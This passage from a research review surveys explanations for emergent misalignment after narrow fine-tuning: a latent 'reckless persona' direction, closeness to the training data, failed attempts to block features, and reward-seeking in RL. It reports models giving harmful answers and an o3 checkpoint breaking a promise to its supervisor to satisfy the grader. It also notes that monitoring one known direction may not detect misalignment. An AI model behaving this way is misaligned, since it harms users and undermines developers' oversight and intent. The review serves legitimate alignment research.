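The runs may have been too similar to reach different solutions. They shared initial weights and data, and schedules with the same learning rate often produced almost identical training curves. Zhang and colleagues accept that the runs may all have ended in the same minimum. Changing the loss itself, as the KL penalty does, seems to matter more here than changing how training lowers it. But the two teams used different models and data, and nobody has yet compared the penalty and the schedules in the same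 experiment.

### A persona already in the model

Another explanation is that the model treats the training data as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice is probably reckless about other things too, so a model trained on such advice would adopt a reckless persona. This would explain why training on the same insecure code causes less general misalignment when the code is presented as part of a lesson on security.

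Nadaf looked for such a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read each response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The response was identical both times, so differences in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf found the main directions in which the activations differed for each of four subjects. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

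Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the identified directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the directions affect misalignment. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so the experiment doesn't separate the general rule from the ability to give any bad advice.

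Nadaf also tested whether fine-tuning favours the persona because it lies in a flat direction of the loss landscape, but none of the directions measured was flat. In each one, the loss rose roughly with the square of the distance, as at an ordinary minimum, and the total curvature was about seven times that of comparable random directions. This agrees with the finding that the general solution strongly affects predictions on pretraining text, since a direction that matters for many predictions should have high curvature. It doesn't conflict with the stability test, because that test added noise at right angles to the learned change.

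The persona may not come from pretraining. Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, and that training could have created it. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained models directly with misaligned ones. The two models' average harmlessness scores had a mean correlation of 0.30 across general user questions, so the pretrained model's scores explain about 9 per cent of the variation in the misaligned model's. Fine-tuning might make a model harmful by erasing some of its safety training, which would let older behaviour return. The modest correlation is consistent with this but suggests that it is not the main cause.

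### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation and argue that misalignment spreads to questions that resemble the training data. They measured the distance from each of 822 chat prompts to the centre of the fine-tuning data, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. They sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the harmfulness of the answers in groups of up to 20, and correlated these averages with distance. The mean correlation across 12 combinations of model and data set was −0.73, so answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to the data.

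Averaging over groups hides differences between individual prompts, so distance would predict a single answer less well. The researchers also reported the layer with the best result for each model. For the advice data sets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to be harmful. For insecure code, closer prompts did not tend to be more open-ended, but the correlation with distance was still strong.

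The effect of changing the data's format supports the same explanation. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. If models had learned only that the speaker was malicious, the format should have mattered less.

When unmodified models were told to act evil, as a test of the persona explanation, the correlation between harm and distance averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as after fine-tuning, to 0.69 for Gemma. A prompted persona therefore sometimes fades with distance too, and the test does not rule out that fine-tuning strengthens a persona more on some prompts than on others.

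The two explanations are compatible if the learned rule can be partly general. In the two-weight example, gradient descent learned a rule between the narrow and general ones, with a harmfulness of 0.83 outside medicine. A real model could have one persona that becomes active more easily on inputs similar to its training data. Li and colleagues' evidence still counts against describing the result as a complete change of character.

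Some reported effects depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but response length largely explained this. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. It describes why misalignment generalises so broadly as an open question.

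Blocking internal features during fine-tuning has also had limited success. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining chosen features prevented broad misalignment during one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with longer training. The network may have come to implement the general rule in another way. If so, monitoring one known direction would not be enough to detect it.

### Equal reward and different aims

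Reinforcement learning can also produce different solutions that the training signal does not distinguish. A reward-seeker is a model that does whatever it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a reward-seeker gets the same reward as a model that simply does what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by fine-tuning copies of a model on invented documents. In one test, the documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The model then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late copy from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training,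 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an early copy the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training. The effect may not be universal, as vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find it in the open model Olmo 3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* proposes that the variety of the training tasks is one such pressure. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.
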